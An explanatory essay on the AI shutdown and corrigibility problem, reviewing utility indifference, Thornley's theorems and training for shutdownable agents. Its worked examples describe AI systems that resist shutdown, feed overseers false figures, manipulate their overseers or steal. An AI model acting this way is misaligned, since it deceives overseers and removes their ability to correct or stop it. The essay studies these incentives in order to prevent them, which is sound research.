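In New York, companies will have to stop using the banned features with under-18s on 1 January, whatever attachments they have encouraged. They can reduce the harm by making the chatbots less affectionate over the weeks before and telling young users that the law is the reason for the change, so that a child is less likely to take it as a rejection.

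## An AI that obeys a shutdown request but can prevent one

Companies can redesign or withdraw a chatbot because it can't stop them. Some AI researchers ask what would happen if a more capable system could influence whether anyone wanted to turn it off. Disobeying a shutdown request would override a preference its overseers already held, while making sure they never wanted to shut it down would prevent that preference from forming.

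Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that aims to book as many operations as possible and always shuts down if the managers tell it to. Late cancellations are rising, so there is a 50% chance that the managers will shut it down at this month's meeting. Continued operation is worth 100 to the system and shutdown is worth 0, so its expected value is 50. If it could reduce the chance of a request to 10%, its expected value would rise to

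$$0.9\times100+0.1\times0=90.$$

These numbers describe only what the system would choose and don't imply that it has feelings about being shut down. It would obey every request but would gain 40 points by making a request less likely. If it could ignore requests, it would score 100 either way and gain nothing by preventing them. So banning the system from overriding requests, with no other safeguard, gives it an incentive to prevent them.

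### The argument in *Corrigibility*

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
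4. Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second requirement is needed because the first stops the system from overriding a shutdown request but not from preventing one. Soares and colleagues model a system that acts, waits while its programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and then acts again. They prove that if the system values shutdown too little, it will give up points to make a press less likely. The hospital's system would give up as many as 44 of its 100 points to reduce the chance of a request from 50% to 10%, since it would then expect $0.9\times56=50.4$ points instead of 50.

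Soares and colleagues think that penalising deception, an obvious remedy, is inadequate because the system would still gain by changing what its overseers believe, and so would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that has no reason to look for such methods.

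In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley raises similar doubts about training a system to be averse to interfering with the shutdown button. The system might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers thought of, and they would have to cover many, including misleading arguments. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the system from interfering when it has an unusually large amount to gain.

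### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed removing the incentive to prevent a shutdown request by compensating the system for shutdown, an approach known as utility indifference. If the hospital's system would score 100 points by continuing to run, it also gets 100 for shutting down, so it gains nothing by preventing a request.

The compensation has to be exactly right. If it were 150, the system would score 125 on average with a 50% chance of a shutdown request and 145 with a 90% chance. It could therefore raise its score by making the managers want to shut it down, perhaps by deliberately causing cancellations. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends systems that aim at their own shutdown, partly because one that escaped human control would turn itself off. The paper acknowledges that such systems would have an incentive to manipulate people,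 but argues that this problem is not so serious.

A fixed sum also stops working when circumstances change. If the hospital opened new operating theatres and another month of operation became worth 200, the system would again gain by avoiding shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the compensation for each action $a$:

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

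Here $U_N$ measures how well the system achieves its normal goal, and $U_S$ measures how well it shuts down. With this term, the system chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button.

Suppose the hospital's system has three ways of reducing the chance of a request to 10%, each of which costs it some bookings.

| What the system does | Cost | Score without compensation | Score with compensation |
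|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Leaves gaps in the timetable, so that fewer operations are cancelled | 10 | 81 | 90 |
| Shows the managers, truthfully, that booking by hand led to more cancellations | 5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Gives the managers false cancellation figures | 1 | 89.1 | 99 |

Without compensation, the system gives false figures because that is the easiest method, but it does nothing once compensation is added. Indifference removes its incentive to win the managers over honestly as well as its incentive to mislead them. If the managers want fewer cancellations, they have to make that part of the system's goal, because the threat of shutdown will no longer motivate it.

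### What indifference leaves out

One aim in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is for an AI to want to keep its off switch working. The version of utility indifference in *Corrigibility* doesn't achieve this. In one example, an AI writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If software that ignored shutdown commands were even slightly better for the building work, the AI would choose it, however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown.

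For the same reason, an indifferent system won't accept any loss in performance to keep its overseers informed. If compiling accurate cancellation figures would mean one fewer booking, the hospital's system won't compile them, and the managers may never learn that they have a reason to shut it down. In that case they don't form the wish to shut it down, even though the system had no incentive to prevent that wish. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that in 2023 Carey and Everitt made it a separate requirement that a system keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial.

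Indifference can also leave an incentive to prevent a request. Suppose a system will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. The system evaluates its options as if nobody will press the shutdown button. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected score rises to 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

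In the reverse case, an indifferent system can gain by preventing its overseers from wanting a shutdown, if they would want one precisely when things were going well by the system's standard. If the programmers would shut the system down after heads, the button stays unpressed only after tails, and the system scores 0. If it could change the programmers so that they no longer wanted to shut it down after heads, it would score 5.

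The 2015 paper concluded that the problem was wide open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has since proved that no single ordinary reward, summed over time, can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method that can be applied to any goal and meets four of the requirements, with an extension for new systems that an AI builds. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), nobody has yet found a way to make a system stably indifferent to correction.

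### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley proves three theorems that apply to more kinds of system than the 2015 results do. "Prefers" here means only that the system reliably chooses one thing over another.

Under the first theorem, a system that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. The second theorem suggests that useful systems will usually have one of these preferences. For example, suppose a system discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the system can lack a preference between the two in at most six.

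The third theorem concerns patience. A useful system should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. But then it would also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101, and a more patient system would give up more.

The second and third theorems assume that the system's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training systems to have incomplete preferences instead. Such a system would have preferences between runs of the same length, but given two runs of different lengths, it would neither prefer one nor be exactly indifferent.

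In Thornley's example, a system cares only about making paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that shutdown comes early | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser would resist, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's system compares only runs of the same length, and allowing shutdown is one paperclip better at each length, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown, even if it knows that it can.

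The argument works only if the system must give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley describes a system that builds a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He suggests having several shutdown methods, so that the system is unlikely to block them all by accident. A system could also accidentally keep its overseers from wanting to shut it down, for instance by leaving bad news out of its reports to keep them short and efficient. The equivalent precaution would be to give overseers several independent sources of information.

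A system that ignores the chance of shutdown also has no reason to behave well in order to avoid it. Suppose an AI can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% risk of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% risk. If it keeps running, it will earn another $100. An ordinary maximiser would work, since working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3. Thornley's system would steal, because stealing leaves the user $1 richer whether or not the system is shut down early. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it to avoid crime. This is a good reply if they discover the theft and it did little harm.

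#### Tests and the cost of neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on small grids where pressing a button delays shutdown, and trained a language model on written versions of the task. They measured how randomly each system chose between short and long runs, and how well it did given the length it chose. On new tasks, the language model scored 0.96 on the first measure and 1.0 on the second, where 1 is best, and the coin collectors scored about 0.75 on both. This is encouraging early evidence that the training generalises, but neither the grids nor the prompts included an overseer whose wishes a system could influence.

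Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such systems have a high "safety tax". If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, the system will press it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the system to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

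Thornley had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that the system, unlike the tax dodger, has no preference between the outcomes whose chances it ignores. That shows the system is consistent, but its users may well prefer that it run longer. They have to decide how much performance to give up for a system that won't resist them.

### Whether a system would welcome the request

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show how hard it is to build an AI that would stop before causing a catastrophe. He compares such an AI to his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone but drops it when asked. An AI that would rather keep running may likewise prefer to stop once someone asks it to, because it cares about human preferences and because the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous.

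This explains why a system would obey a request better than it explains why it would leave people free to make one. A dog that drops things on request may still prefer to eat them out of sight. Thorstad could reply that a system that treats requests as evidence has a reason to let people make them, just as a good doctor wants to hear about side effects. That seems right if the system shares its overseers' aims and they know what it knows. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when information is incomplete, an AI can have reason to avoid shutdown even if it has the same payoffs as a perfectly rational human.

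The AI's aims can also be wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how to do it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being stopped from drugging people. People it had already drugged might be too content to try to stop it.

### Good and bad ways of making a request unnecessary

Soares and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of making a shutdown request less likely are harmless. For example, a system might reassure its programmers by taking extra care that a new subsystem obeys shutdown commands. In the hospital, a better timetable, an honest comparison or false figures could each leave the managers content to keep the system running.

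The managers' preference about shutdown is then the same in all three cases, but they also want fewer cancellations, which only the better timetable achieves, and they want to base their decision on accurate figures. False figures frustrate that last wish, just as covert steering frustrates a user who objects to it. The system may also wrong patients if accurate figures would have led the managers to protect them.

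The methods also differ in how they affect the reasons for a shutdown. The better timetable removes a reason, the honest comparison shows that a reason was weaker than it seemed, and the false figures hide a reason that still exists. Colburn's test for covert influence also separates the false figures from the other two methods. The managers could learn about the timetable or the comparison and remain content for the same reason, but the false figures would no longer reassure them once they knew the figures were false.

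Even if the honest comparison would have persuaded the managers, so that the false figures changed neither their decision nor the number of cancellations, they would still have a complaint. The system would have reassured them just as readily if booking by hand had been far safer. They were lucky that it wasn't, like the people in Pettit's example whose powerful master happens to be in a good mood.

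Dependence is a harder case because it needs no deception. The system might openly take over so much work that turning it off would mean cancelling a month of operations. The managers know this and prefer to keep it running, so their preference passes Colburn's test. But any reason to shut the system down remains, and the system has only made it harder to act on. As with the fox, the managers' preference has adapted to their options. A hospital can reasonably accept such dependence, as it does with electricity, but the managers need a chance to refuse it or arrange a backup while refusing is still easy.

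A system's motive matters less for judging whether it wrongs anyone than for predicting what it will do next. A system that improves the timetable only to avoid shutdown wrongs the managers no more than an employee who works hard to keep a job. But it will switch to false figures when they become easier to produce than real improvements, so the managers should check the cancellation figures against records it doesn't control.
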